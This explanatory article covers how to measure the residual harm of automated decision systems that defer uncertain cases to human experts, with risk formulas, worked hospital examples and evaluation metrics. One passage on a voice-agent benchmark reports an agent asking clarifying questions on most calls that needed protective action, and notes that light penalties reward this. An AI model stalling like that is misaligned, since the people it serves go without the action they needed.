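# Measuring the residual harm of automated decisions when uncertain cases are deferred to human experts

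## How automated decision systems pass uncertain cases to people

An automated decision system decides cases such as medical scans, benefit claims or social media posts. In many of these systems, a model decides the cases it is likely to get right, and a person with the relevant training decides the rest. This handover is called deferral. It saves expert time, and it should remove some of the model's mistakes, because the expert gets the cases on which the model does worst. The model still makes mistakes on the cases it keeps, and the harm they do is hard to measure because nobody reads those cases again to find them.

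In breast cancer screening, software can clear the mammograms (breast X-rays) that look safest and leave the others to radiologists. In fraud checks, a bank or a benefits agency can pay the claims that look ordinary and send the unusual ones to an investigator. In content moderation, a platform can delete a post based on a model's output or pass it to a reviewer.

### The path of one case

*Learning Paradigms for Hybrid Decision-Making Systems* (Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems in which people and models share the work, uses skin cancer as its example throughout. The input is a photograph of a mole. A model, fitted beforehand to photographs with known diagnoses, predicts whether the mole is melanoma or benign. The model also attaches a confidence score, a number that ranks predictions from most to least likely to be right. The clinic sets a threshold in advance.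 If the score reaches the threshold, the prediction becomes an automated decision, which takes effect with no person reviewing the case. If the score is lower, the photograph goes to a dermatologist, who decides.

Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues (2025), in *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems*, describe such a system as three functions: a model f, an expert h, and a policy that picks between them. Write x for the case, s(x) for its confidence score and t for the threshold. The policy then comes down to two lines:

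- if s(x) ≥ t, the decision is f(x), the model's prediction;
- if s(x) < t, the decision is h(x), the expert's decision.

Some systems defer cases with high scores instead of low ones. Mammography software usually scores the likelihood of cancer, so it can clear exams with low scores and sends those with high scores to a radiologist.

The threshold determines how cases are divided between the system and people. Coverage is the share of all cases that the system decides automatically, and the deferral rate is one minus coverage. An operator who wants 70% coverage can score a set of past cases and put the threshold at the value that 70% of them reach. Other operators set the threshold according to the errors they want to avoid. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) reviewed 13 studies and found both approaches. Dahlblom's team in Malmö chose a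 cut-off meant to clear about half of the exams. Yala's team in the United States set the cut-off low enough to keep for human reading all the cancers that radiologists had caught in a validation set. A system can also have two cut-offs. In a Danish simulation by Lauritzen's team, software cleared exams that scored below 5 and recalled women whose exams scored above 9.989, both without a radiologist, while two radiologists read everything in between.

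Coverage varies widely in practice. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 11 studies in which software sorted out normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. The share it sorted ranged from 15.0% to 99.8%. The only large study done under real working conditions reported 54.8%, and it came from the lead author's own team. High coverage does not mean a system is good. The reviewers calculated that the software with the highest coverage cleared 1,011 of the 3,033 abnormal X-rays.

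Separate parts of a system can make predictions and route cases. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes one model that predicts whether a post is, for instance, hate speech, and a second system that deletes the post, demotes it or sends it to a review team. The routing rule may use only the model's own confidence (selective prediction), or it may also use data on where the expert tends to make mistakes (learning to defer). Routing can also depend on the stakes. According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), the company is moving in phases towards AI-first enforcement, while people continue to make the most complex and high-impact decisions, such as those on final appeals against disabled accounts.

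Automated systems pass uncertain cases to people only if they are designed to do so. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) lists the belief that automated systems will hand over unusual cases as one of several flawed assumptions. A system with no mechanism for handing over a case may register high uncertainty and decide anyway. In the paper's example, a welfare eligibility system that finds income records conflicting with the income a claimant declared should alert an official and, where necessary, transfer the case.

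Even when the handover works as designed, it can miss errors. Punzi and colleagues point out that standard training teaches a model to make predictions but not to estimate its own uncertainty, so it can assign high confidence to a wrong answer. For example, a model may give a wrong label and a high score to a mole unlike any in its training photographs. The score is above the threshold, so the case is not sent to a person. Deferral based on confidence is least able to remove errors of this kind.

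### Deferral and advice

In deferral, the expert decides the case in place of the model. In many other systems that involve both a person and a model, the model's output is advice, which the expert sees before making the decision. Punzi and colleagues draw this distinction between abstention, in which each case goes either to the model or to the person, and human oversight, in which a person accepts or rejects the model's prediction.

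The same survey distinguishes deferral from an older idea, the reject option, in which a model incurs a fixed penalty for withholding its answer and the theory does not specify who then handles the case. Madras and colleagues, cited in the survey, showed that rejection is a special case of deferral in which every handover carries the same penalty. That assumption rarely suits a clinic, where the penalty for handing over a scan depends on whether the radiologist then reads it correctly.

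Breast screening has examples of both deferral and advice, and the labels given to studies do not always distinguish the two. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports that the Swedish trial MASAI randomly assigned over 100,000 women to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists. In the AI arm, software sent low-risk exams to one radiologist and high-risk exams to two, and it also helped the radiologists with detection. Sossavi and colleagues classify MASAI as triage, alongside studies in which software clears exams without a radiologist reading them. But a radiologist read every exam in MASAI, so its coverage was zero and its results cannot show how many cancers would go unnoticed in exams that no one reads.

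The distinction matters for measurement because advice changes what the expert decides. EDPS cites an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with ratings suggested by AI. The radiologists were significantly less accurate when the suggestions were wrong, whatever their experience. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output because a machine produced it. The same paper describes a tool that police in Durham, England, began using in 2017 to sort people by their risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision on custody or rehabilitation, but they frequently followed the tool.

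A system like Durham's formally makes no automated decisions, so a count of the errors in its automated decisions would be zero. EDPS proposes that an organisation should presume a system to be automated where staff rely heavily on its recommendations. That seems the right starting point for an audit. In a mixed design, the system defers a case but also shows the expert the model's prediction. This counts as deferral because the expert still decides, but an error rate for experts working unaided may no longer apply.

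### Error, risk and harm

An error is a decision that differs from the correct answer, so counting errors requires a reference standard for what is correct. In *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026) counted a mammogram as positive if tissue analysis confirmed breast cancer within 12 months, and as negative if 12 months of follow-up led to no such diagnosis.

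Risk, in the statistical sense, is expected loss. The analyst assigns a loss to each combination of decision and correct answer, and the risk is the average of that loss over the cases in question:

risk = E[loss(decision, correct answer)]

If every error has a loss of 1 and every correct decision a loss of 0, the risk is the error rate. With other losses, the two can differ. As an invented example, suppose a missed tumour has a loss of 10 and a needless recall a loss of 1. A system that misses one tumour and needlessly recalls five healthy people in 1,000 cases has an error rate of 0.6% and a risk of (10 + 5) / 1,000, or 0.015. People must choose these weights by judging how much each kind of error matters. "Risk" also has another meaning in medicine, where the "risk score" from mammography software is an estimate of how likely a patient is to have cancer.

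The number of errors an automated system makes does not closely track the harm to people, such as a tumour found a year late or a family left without its benefit payment. Bernstein and colleagues ran a simulation on 114,229 past mammograms from a single centre, all already read by radiologists, in which a model called Mirai cleared every exam with a risk score of 0.20 or below. The model would have cleared 85,220 exams, about three quarters, including 223 from women with cancer. All 223 would have been errors, but the radiologists had also missed 82 of these cancers. Automation would therefore have made a difference only to the other 141 women, whom the radiologists had recalled and the model would have cleared.

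Among the women whose exams the model would have cleared, the radiologists had recalled 5,803 who did not have cancer. Automation would have spared them further imaging and, for some, a biopsy.

Harm can occur even when the final decision is correct. EDPS mentions systems that pick out people for arrest and search. If an officer reviews the case and releases the suspect, the final decision is correct, but the police have still detained an innocent person.

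Residual harm is the harm to people from the decisions a system still makes automatically after it defers other cases to experts. It excludes harm from experts' mistakes on the deferred cases, which an assessment of the whole service has to include. Counterfactual harm is a narrower idea that covers only people who would have been better off if their case had been decided the other way, for instance by an expert. When expert reading is the comparison, the 141 women in the simulation count as counterfactually harmed, but the 82 do not.

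### A running example: 10,000 scans

All the numbers in this example are invented. A hospital has 10,000 scans to sort. If a model decided every one, it would get 800 wrong. The hospital instead sets a threshold at which the model decides 7,000 scans and defers 3,000 to experts, so coverage is 70%.

| Invented example | Scans | Errors if the model decided | Errors if experts decided | Errors with deferral |
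|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decided automatically | 7,000 | 140 | 150 | 140 |
| Deferred to experts | 3,000 | 660 | 450 | 450 |
| All scans | 10,000 | 800 | 600 | 590 |

The scans deferred because of their low confidence scores are fewer than a third of the total but contain 660 of the model's 800 errors. These scans are also harder for experts, who get 450 of them wrong but would get only 150 wrong among the other 7,000. With deferral, the hospital has 590 errors, 210 fewer than the model would make alone and 10 fewer than experts would make if they read every scan.

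On the 7,000 automated scans, the model makes 140 errors where experts would make 150. Some patients may still be worse off with automation, because the model and the experts may misread different scans. Experts might have correctly read all 140 scans that the model misread, and misread 150 others, or the two sets of errors might overlap almost entirely. Both cases are consistent with the totals, but the harm to individual patients would be very different.

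A real hospital would also know much less than the table shows. It could run the model on the 3,000 deferred scans and count the 660 errors once the diagnoses came in. It could not count the 150 because, as Palomba and colleagues observe of this kind of system, the expert's answer exists only for the cases that the expert received. The 140 would also be hidden unless patients came back ill or someone checked.

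Even when every count is known, the error rate depends on which errors and which cases are included. The European Commission's summary of what the EU's Digital Services Act requires of online platforms includes "the accuracy and rate of error" of their automated moderation systems, a phrase that does not specify a denominator. A hospital under a similar duty could report 2% by dividing its 140 automated errors by 7,000, 1.4% by dividing them by 10,000, or 5.9% by adding the experts' 450 errors and dividing the sum by 10,000.

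## How to count the deferred cases

The hospital's figures of 2%, 1.4% and 5.9% come from treating the 3,000 deferred scans in three different ways. An analyst can also assign a fixed penalty to every deferral, or count every deferral as an error.

In the formulas, N is the number of cases. For each case, a is 1 if the system decides it and 0 if it defers, m is the loss from the model's prediction, and e is the loss from the expert's decision. In the running example, both losses are 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Each deferral counts as c errors, so if c = 0.1, ten deferrals count as much as one error. Σ means the sum over all cases.

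| Treatment of a deferred case | Formula | Invented example | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it out (selective risk) | Σ a·m / Σ a | 140 / 7,000 = 2.0% | How often is an automated decision wrong? |
| Count it as no error (joint risk) | Σ a·m / N | 140 / 10,000 = 1.4% | What share of all cases end in an automated error? |
| Score the expert's decision (system risk) | Σ [a·m + (1 − a)·e] / N | 590 / 10,000 = 5.9% | How often is the final decision wrong, whoever made it? |
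| Charge a fixed price c | Σ [a·m + (1 − a)·c] / N | 4.4% at c = 0.1 | What do automated errors and handovers cost together? |
| Count it as an error | Σ [a·m + (1 − a)] / N | 3,140 / 10,000 = 31.4% | How often does the model fail to give a correct answer of its own? |

The fixed penalty formula gives joint risk when c = 0 and counts every deferral as an error when c = 1. System risk replaces the fixed penalty with the expert's actual loss. Experts misread 450 of the 3,000 deferred scans, or 15%, so setting c = 0.15 would give the same 5.9% as system risk.

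### Errors among automated decisions

The vocabulary comes from research on classifiers that can decline to answer. As *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) recounts, Chow described the trade-off between errors and rejections in 1970, and El-Yaniv and Wiener used the terms coverage and selective risk in 2010. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) gave joint risk its other name, generalized risk, in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*. *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (2026) uses the same quantity and describes it as the mass of accepted errors.

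Selective risk is the probability of an error given that the system decided the case. Joint risk is the probability that the system decides a case and gets it wrong. Coverage connects them:

joint risk = coverage × selective risk = 0.70 × 2.0% = 1.4%

Traub and colleagues suggest using selective risk to tell a patient how likely an accepted prediction is to be wrong. If the model decided the patient's scan, that scan is one of the 7,000 accepted cases, and the risk to report is 2.0%, or one in 50. Including the 3,000 deferred scans in the denominator would understate the risk.

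This risk is still an average over the group. Suppose that, in the invented example, 10 of the 140 errors fall among the 2,000 scans with the highest confidence scores and 130 among the other 5,000. The risk is then 0.5% for the higher-confidence scans and 2.6% for the rest.

An operator usually wants to know how many automated errors the service will produce, in order to plan follow-up checks or set aside money for claims. Joint risk multiplied by the total number of cases gives that number. Selective risk can mislead here. Suppose a second hospital automates only 2,000 of its 10,000 scans, with a selective risk of 3%. Each automated decision there is more likely to be wrong, but the hospital produces 60 automated errors, compared with 140 at the first. Traub and colleagues make a similar argument for judging a system as a whole, and they use joint risk as the basis for their summary measure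 over all thresholds.

### Deferring more to look better

Both measures improve when a system defers more, whether or not patients benefit. The figures below are invented. Suppose the first hospital raises its threshold until the model decides only the 2,000 scans with the highest scores. The model gets 10 of these wrong, and experts would have got 20 wrong.

| Coverage | Automated errors | Expert errors | Selective risk | Joint risk | System risk |
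|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 800 | 0 | 8.0% | 8.0% | 8.0% |
| 70% | 140 | 450 | 2.0% | 1.4% | 5.9% |
| 20% | 10 | 580 | 0.5% | 0.1% | 5.9% |
| 0% | 0 | 600 | undefined | 0% | 6.0% |

When coverage drops from 70% to 20%, selective risk falls to a quarter of what it was, but the number of wrong results stays at 590 and experts have 5,000 more scans to read. At full deferral, joint risk is zero even though patients receive 600 wrong results, and selective risk is undefined because there are no automated decisions to divide by.

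Raising the threshold never increases joint risk, because each newly deferred case removes at most one automated error. Selective risk falls only if errors tend to have low confidence scores.

Published results often compare accuracy on the accepted cases with accuracy on all cases. In *Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives*, Ali, Li and colleagues (2026) built a classifier for orthopaedic notes in English, Hindi and Punjabi. They added a check that deferred a note if the model's confidence was low, if the symptoms did not support the predicted category, or if the language posed a risk. On 5,000 held-out notes, the system accepted 72.3% and classified 84.4% of those correctly. Without deferral, it classified 71.5% of all the notes correctly.

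The 12.9-point gain in accuracy applies only to the notes that the check accepted, not to the whole service. These percentages imply about 560 errors among some 3,600 accepted notes. Another 860 or so of the model's errors were among the 1,400 notes that the check deferred. Ali and colleagues had not yet tested the system with clinicians reviewing the deferred notes, so it is unknown how many of those 860 errors a clinician would have corrected. They also define risk reduction as the share of the model's errors that the check prevents from being accepted automatically. It is about 60% here, but it would be 100% for a check that deferred every note.

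An operator can guard against this by setting a minimum coverage as well as a maximum selective risk. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* proposes setting both, and finds that earlier work maximises or reports coverage without guaranteeing that both limits are met.

Another safeguard is to count unnecessary deferrals. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of medical reasoning over patient records, uses two rates for this. The over-commitment rate is the share of cases without a definite answer in which the system gives one anyway. The over-abstention rate is the share of cases with a definite answer in which the system abstains. A system that always abstains scores a perfect 0% for over-commitment but 100% for over-abstention. To calculate these rates, someone must label in advance which cases have a definite answer, and many operators will not have such labels.

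The same benchmark counts missing or unreadable verdicts as wrong. An operator also needs a rule for such cases. If the software crashes on a scan, the scan is neither an automated decision nor a deliberate deferral, so it may be left out of every figure.

### Scoring what the expert decided

System risk follows a deferred case to its outcome. Palomba and colleagues write it as the sum of two expected losses, the model's on the cases it keeps and the expert's on the cases it passes on. In terms that a hospital can report:

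system risk = coverage × selective risk + deferral rate × expert error on deferred cases

In the running example this is 0.70 × 2.0% + 0.30 × 15%, or 1.4% + 4.5% = 5.9%.

Deferring more cases no longer lowers system risk unless the experts do better than the model on those cases. But system risk can still look acceptable when the automated decisions are poor, if the experts are good enough to offset them. Imagine another hospital with the same division of scans, where the model gets 440 of its 7,000 wrong and the experts get only 150 of their 3,000 wrong. That hospital also has 590 errors and a system risk of 5.9%. Its selective risk is 6.3%, about three times as high as the first hospital's, and about three quarters of its errors fall on patients whose scans no expert saw. Anyone concerned with residual harm should prefer the first hospital, even though the two have the same system risk.

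### Charging a price for each deferral

System risk also leaves out expert time. *Conformance as a Distribution* (deVadoss, 2026) proves that an incident-reporting metric that counts failures but ignores the number of handovers rates a human fallback as better whenever it fails less often than the system, however much expert time it uses. If the system fails at rate p₁, the fallback fails at a lower rate p₂, and the expert time per case is equivalent to f failures, a handover is worthwhile only if f is smaller than p₁ − p₂, the average number of failures it prevents. The proof is elementary, and all the numerical evidence in the paper is synthetic.

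The comparison can still help a hospital decide whether to defer. On the 3,000 deferred scans, the model would be wrong 22% of the time, and the experts are wrong 15% of the time. Deferral therefore results in 7 fewer errors per 100 scans, which is worthwhile if the hospital is willing to pay for about 14 expert readings to prevent one error.

A fixed penalty per deferred case can include this cost. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) adds the cost of a review to the expected consequence of the reviewer's mistakes. If the cost of a review is equivalent to 0.02 errors and experts are wrong 15% of the time, c = 0.17 and the running example comes to (140 + 3,000 × 0.17) / 10,000, or 6.5%.

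Without data on the experts, the analyst has to guess c, and the conclusion can depend on that guess. At c = 0.1 the result is 4.4%, so deferral looks much better than the model alone, at 8.0%. At c = 0.5 the result is 16.4%, and deferral looks harmful. The two policies break even at c = 0.22. Using a single value of c for every deferral also ignores that an expert will find some scans much harder than others.

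*Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (Mangla, 2026), a single-author preprint from September, tested how much such a penalty affects a ranking. It presents VoxParity, a benchmark of 183 scenarios, nearly all of them phone or radio calls in which the words stay the same but the sound changes the right action. In one, a medical monitor beeps in the background as a customer agrees to let a utility company disconnect their service, so the rules require the disconnection to be put on hold.

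Mangla ran 28 voice agents and weighted their outcomes:

- 1.0 for carrying out the routine request when the call needed protective action;
- 0.5 for a missed duty, such as taking no action on such a call;
- 0.2 for a protective action on an ordinary call;
- 0.1 for a clarifying question or a hand-off.

Each outcome also had a severity weight, from 1 for friction in the service to 10 for a threat to life. When Mangla replaced the severity scale of 10, 5, 4, 2 and 1 with 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, the ranking of the systems did not change (the rank correlation was 1.00). Two other changes did alter the order in the middle of the ranking. One was counting each deferral as half an error, and the other was counting only the cases in which an agent wrongly carried out the routine request, a rule that does not penalize deferral.

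Both severity scales rank the harms in the same order, so the test does not rule out a larger effect from a scale that ranks them differently. Still, although the amount of harm assigned to each deferral usually gets less scrutiny than the severity weights, it deserves at least as much.

A low penalty for clarifying questions can reward an agent for asking instead of acting. Nemotron-3-Nano-Omni asked a clarifying question on 73% of the calls that needed protection, and its strict accuracy was 9%. Its weighted risk was 9.0 per 100 calls, the same as that of Qwen3.8-Omni, which scored more than three times as high for correct actions on calls with an audible cue. If severity is ignored, a penalty of 0.1 per question adds about 0.07 to Nemotron's average loss on calls that needed protection. A penalty of 0.5 would add about 0.37.

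Mangla's category of deferral includes questions put back to the caller as well as handovers to an expert. The benchmark also scores only the agent's first turn, so it has no later decision to score and must assign some penalty to deferrals. An operator who has the experts' decisions can score them directly and needs a penalty only for the experts' time.

### Counting deferrals as errors

Researchers who evaluate medical tests face a similar choice when a result is indeterminate. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* advises against excluding patients with such results, because the remaining patients may be an unrepresentative set of clear cases. It recommends reporting indeterminate results separately and estimating accuracy with a conservative rule called "intention to diagnose", which counts an indeterminate result as a false negative if the patient has the disease and as a false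 positive if not.

*Large Language Models Meet Gynecologic Ultrasound* applied this rule to ChatGPT's classification of 300 masses near the uterus as benign or malignant. The main analysis counted inconclusive answers as misclassifications, and a second analysis left them out. This choice can change a test's measured accuracy. *A trivariate meta-analysis of diagnostic studies accounting for prevalence and non-evaluable subjects* re-analysed 26 studies of coronary CT using several methods of handling unreadable scans. Compared with leaving those scans out, one method gave a significantly lower specificity (the share of healthy people the test clears), and another gave a lower sensitivity (the share of diseased people it detects).

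The rule makes sense for a test that has to give an answer alone. Applied to deferral, it shows how often the model's user would have no correct answer if no expert were available. It is a poor measure of harm because it counts a scan that an expert reads correctly the same as a tumour that the model misses. In the running example, the rule gives 31.4% with deferral and 8.0% without. A hospital that followed it would switch deferral off and accept 210 more wrong results.

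### The model alone and experts alone

The hospital can interpret a system risk of 5.9% only by comparing it with the alternatives. With deferral, the system makes 210 fewer errors than the model alone, but only 10 fewer than experts alone. If experts at the hospital already read every scan, the relevant difference is 10, which could easily be due to chance if the model and the experts misread different scans. The stronger reason to adopt the system would be that experts no longer have to read 7,000 of the scans.

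Palomba and colleagues prove that the gain over the model alone equals the deferral rate multiplied by the experts' advantage on the deferred cases. In the running example, 0.30 × (22% − 15%) gives 2.1 percentage points, the difference between 8.0% and 5.9%. A large advantage on a few cases can therefore look small in the total. In their hate speech experiment, people were 29.5 points more accurate than the model on the posts deferred at 90% coverage, which improved the whole system's accuracy by about 3 points.

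On images of galaxies, a rise in system accuracy was weak evidence that deferral helped. System accuracy rose at 80% and 90% coverage, but the experts' advantage over the model on the deferred images was not statistically significant after a correction for multiple tests. Below 70% coverage, the model was more accurate than the experts on the deferred images.

Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, simulated deferral on past mammograms from the German screening programme and compared it with a single radiologist alone and the model alone. In the external test data, the radiologist detected 87.2% of the cancers and correctly cleared 93.4% of the healthy women, while the model detected 84.6% and correctly cleared 91.3%. The combination beat the radiologist by 2.6 percentage points on detection and 1.0 on correct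 clearance, and the model correctly cleared 63.0% of exams without a radiologist.

Vara, a company that employed several of the researchers, funded the study. The simulation showed a gain over a single radiologist, but two radiologists read each exam in the programme. The dataset contained only cancers that screening had found, so the two readers together had found all of them. The simulation therefore cannot show whether the programme as a whole would detect more cancers.

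A team of model and experts need not beat both baselines, the model alone and the experts alone, at every threshold. If it defers every case, it performs the same as the experts, and if it defers none, it performs the same as the model. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) tested a rule for sharing cases among several experts and found that the team beat both the model and the best expert over a range of intermediate settings. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) reports a stronger result, with the team beating both baselines at every coverage between 0 and 1. In its benchmark, however, human performance varies with workload, whereas the running example assumes that experts are as accurate on each scan when they read all 10,000 as when they read 3,000.

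### The minimum to report

A report on a deferring system should give at least these six figures, shown here for the invented example:

- coverage: 70%;
- selective risk: 2.0%;
- expert error on deferred cases: 15%;
- system risk: 5.9%;
- error rate of the model alone: 8.0%;
- error rate of experts alone: 6.0%.

Readers can check the system risk against the coverage and the two separate error rates, and can multiply coverage by selective risk to get the joint risk. They will also see the drop in coverage if an operator raises the threshold to improve the selective risk, and can tell from the two error rates if good experts are making up for a poor model.

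A hospital that has never had experts read a sample of the automated cases should report that it has no figure for experts alone. Using a figure from a published study would be risky, since the study's patients and readers may differ from the hospital's.

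## Deferring on the model's own confidence

Selective prediction uses only the model's confidence scores, so a hospital can choose which scans to defer without knowing its experts' error rates.

### Chow's rule

The oldest rule of this kind, which Chow published in 1970, starts from a fixed price per deferral. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, restate it and compare it with two alternatives. Suppose that a wrong automated decision costs 1, a correct one costs 0, and every deferral costs c, as in the fixed-price formula above. Write r(x) for the probability that the model's prediction for case x is wrong. The expected cost of deciding the case automatically is then

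r(x) × 1 + [1 − r(x)] × 0 = r(x)

and the cost of deferring it is c. The total cost is a sum over cases, and the choice for one case does not affect the cost of another. The total is therefore lowest when the system takes the cheaper option each time:

- if r(x) < c, decide automatically;
- if r(x) > c, defer.

If the chance of error equals the deferral loss, deferring and keeping the scan have the same expected loss. With the deferral loss of 0.17 used earlier, the rule defers a scan with a 40% chance of error, which reduces the expected loss by 0.23. It keeps a scan with a 10% chance of error, because the expected loss of 0.10 is smaller than the deferral loss. When there are only two possible answers, the more likely one is wrong at most half the time, so the rule never defers if the deferral loss is above 0.5.

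The rule applies to each case separately, and an average over the deferred cases can hide a badly placed threshold. In the running example, the model is wrong on 22% of the 3,000 deferred scans, so if each deferral counts as 0.17 of an error, deferring all of them is better than deferring none. But a scan just below the threshold might have an error probability of only 5%, and deferring that scan is worse than keeping the model's decision by 0.12 of an error. The threshold is in the right place when scans near it have an error probability of about 17%.

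Many operators cannot say how bad a deferral is compared with an error, especially if errors harm patients and deferrals take up staff time. They can instead set a limit on selective risk and automate as many cases as the limit allows, or set a minimum coverage and make selective risk as low as possible. Franc and colleagues prove that both aims lead to a rule of the same form as Chow's. The rule automates the cases with the lowest r(x), up to a cut-off that depends on the aim, and defers the rest.

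An operator who compares r(x) with a price needs a confidence score that gives r(x) itself, as a probability. To meet a coverage target, the operator needs only a score that ranks the cases correctly.

### Where confidence scores come from

No operator knows r(x), so operators use a confidence score in its place, usually the top class probability. A classifier typically outputs one number per class, and the numbers add up to 1. If it gives a mole 0.92 for benign and 0.08 for melanoma, the prediction is benign, the score is 0.92 and the estimated chance of error is 0.08. This estimate is reliable if the model is calibrated, meaning, for example, that 92% of the predictions with a score of 0.92 are correct. Top class probability is the best possible score for a calibrated classifier, a result that Sarkar, Li and colleagues (2026) credit to Chow in *Leveraging Data to Say No*.

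A simple variant uses the gap between the scores of the best answer and the runner-up. Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *One Score, Two Decisions*, found that this gap can work where the top score fails. They tested Exomiser, which ranks candidate genes from a patient's symptoms, on patients with ultra-rare diseases. Its first answer was correct for 13.3% of all the patients and for 29.0% of the tenth with the largest gap. The top score was not a reliable way to select cases. They attribute the difference to some patients' records raising or lowering all the candidates' scores together. Subtracting one score from another removes that shared part.

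Another family of scores measures disagreement between predictions. An operator can train several models and count how often they differ, or run one model several times with random parts of it switched off (Monte Carlo dropout). If the answers vary, confidence is low. Both methods take several runs per case instead of one. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues, 2025) cites work suggesting that groups of models help mainly by making better predictions, and may do little to improve the confidence score itself.

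A third option is a failure predictor, a second model trained on labelled cases to predict where the first tends to err. Franc and colleagues built one that estimated the first model's loss on each case and another that learned to rank cases so that errors came last. They report that the ranking version consistently beat common baselines.

Traub and colleagues compared 13 scores, including versions of all three kinds. None beat top class probability in every experiment, though Monte Carlo dropout did in most settings.

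Language models need other scores when they write free text, because there is no fixed list of answers to assign probabilities to. For image captions, Sarkar and colleagues use a separate model to measure how well the caption matches the image. Other systems ask the language model to state its confidence, or ask it the same question ten times and count how often the answers agree. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) compares these two methods with its own. In the most confident tenth of cases, 90% of answers were correct with stated confidence, 87% with ten-sample agreement, and 98% with the new method.

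### Setting a threshold for a target coverage

To reach a target coverage, an operator chooses the threshold from the ranked scores of past cases and doesn't need to know the correct answers. If the target is not a whole number of cases, the operator has to round. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of image classifiers, rounds up, so a target of 80% of 1,218 cases becomes 975 cases.

Tied scores can make the target impossible to hit. If 2,000 scans share the score at the threshold, the system must accept them all, defer them all, or accept a random share. Franc and colleagues include the random share in their optimal rule for this reason. Ties are likely when a model states its confidence in round numbers.

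A threshold also depends on the cases used to set it. *Auditing System-1 Models on Biosecurity-Relevant Benchmarks* (2026) applied one cut-off, a confidence of at least 0.9, to a single model on several sets of questions. The model was wrong on 3.9% of its confident answers about biology, 7.5% of those about cybersecurity and 38.1% of those about the scientific literature, although the last group had only 21 answers and its 95% interval runs from 21% to 59%. Even a difference like that between 3.9% and 7.5% would nearly double the selective risk for a hospital that reused a threshold from another site.

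### Drawing a risk-coverage curve

A risk-coverage curve shows selective risk at every possible threshold. Drawing one requires a set of cases with known answers:

1. Run the model on every case and record its confidence score and whether it was wrong.
2. Sort the cases from most to least confident.
3. Accept only the first case, and calculate the coverage and the selective risk.
4. Accept the first two, then the first three, and so on, repeating the calculation until every case is accepted.
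5. Plot selective risk against coverage.

The table does this for ten invented cases, including one error. The error has the fifth-highest confidence score in one version and the highest in the other.

| Cases accepted | Selective risk, error at rank 5 | Joint risk, error at rank 5 | Selective risk, error at rank 1 | Joint risk, error at rank 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 10% |
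| 2 | 0% | 0% | 50% | 10% |
| 3 | 0% | 0% | 33.3% | 10% |
| 4 | 0% | 0% | 25% | 10% |
| 5 | 20% | 10% | 20% | 10% |
| 6 | 16.7% | 10% | 16.7% | 10% |
| 7 | 14.3% | 10% | 14.3% | 10% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 10% | 12.5% | 10% |
| 9 | 11.1% | 10% | 11.1% | 10% |
| 10 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Average | 8.5% | 6% | 29.3% | 10% |

Every curve ends at the model's overall error rate. A random confidence score gives, on average, a flat line at that rate. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) uses this line as its baseline for evaluating molecule identification. A perfect confidence score keeps selective risk at zero until the system has accepted every correct prediction.

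### The area under the curve

The averages in the bottom row are the two common summaries of a whole curve. The area under the risk-coverage curve, or AURC, is the average selective risk over all coverage levels. The area under the generalized risk-coverage curve, or AUGRC, is the average joint risk. If E(k) is the number of errors among the k most confident cases, then

AURC = (1/N) Σ E(k)/k

AUGRC = (1/N) Σ E(k)/N

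with each sum running from k = 1 to N. Lower is better for both. Franc and colleagues give AURC a plain reading: it is the selective risk an operator should expect if the coverage were picked at random.

Moving the one error from rank 5 to rank 1 raises AURC by a factor of about 3.5, from 0.085 to 0.293, and AUGRC by a factor of about 1.7, from 0.06 to 0.10. AURC counts the error at rank 1 as one wrong answer out of one, then one out of two, then one out of three, and so on, and averages these values. AUGRC always counts the same error as one out of ten.

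Zhou and colleagues derive the weight AURC gives to an error at each confidence rank. In a large sample, an error made with higher confidence than a share G of all cases has a weight of −ln(1 − G), relative to an average weight of 1. The weight is about 0.7 at the middle of the ranking and 4.6 at the 99th percentile. Among 10,000 scans, an error on the most confident scan counts almost ten times as much as an average error. In AUGRC, the weight rises linearly with confidence rank, and no error counts more than about twice the average.

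AURC became popular because it corrected a flaw in AUROC, the measure researchers previously used to judge confidence scores. AUROC here is the chance that a randomly chosen correct prediction has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Ding, Liu and colleagues (2019) showed in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* that a model can improve its AUROC by making more mistakes. Out of an image classifier's 10,000 predictions, they turned 300 of the least confident correct ones into errors. Accuracy fell from 95.3% to 92.3% and AURC correctly worsened by 38%, but AUROC rose from 93.7% to 98.1% because many more of the errors now had low scores.

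Traub and colleagues accept that a summary has to reflect the model's accuracy as well as the order of the scores, but they argue that AURC combines the two badly. They set five requirements for a summary over all thresholds:

- it responds to both the accuracy of the model and the ranking of its errors;
- if one of these improves and the other stays the same, the summary improves;
- its measure of ranking quality has a clear interpretation, based on how far the ranking is from a perfect one;
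- it works with any confidence score, including scores that are not probabilities;
- it works with measures of error other than right or wrong.

By their analysis AURC fails on the requirements about improvement and interpretation, and AUGRC meets all five. They also prove that AUGRC depends only on accuracy and AUROC when errors are simply right or wrong:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × accuracy × error rate + ½ × (error rate)²

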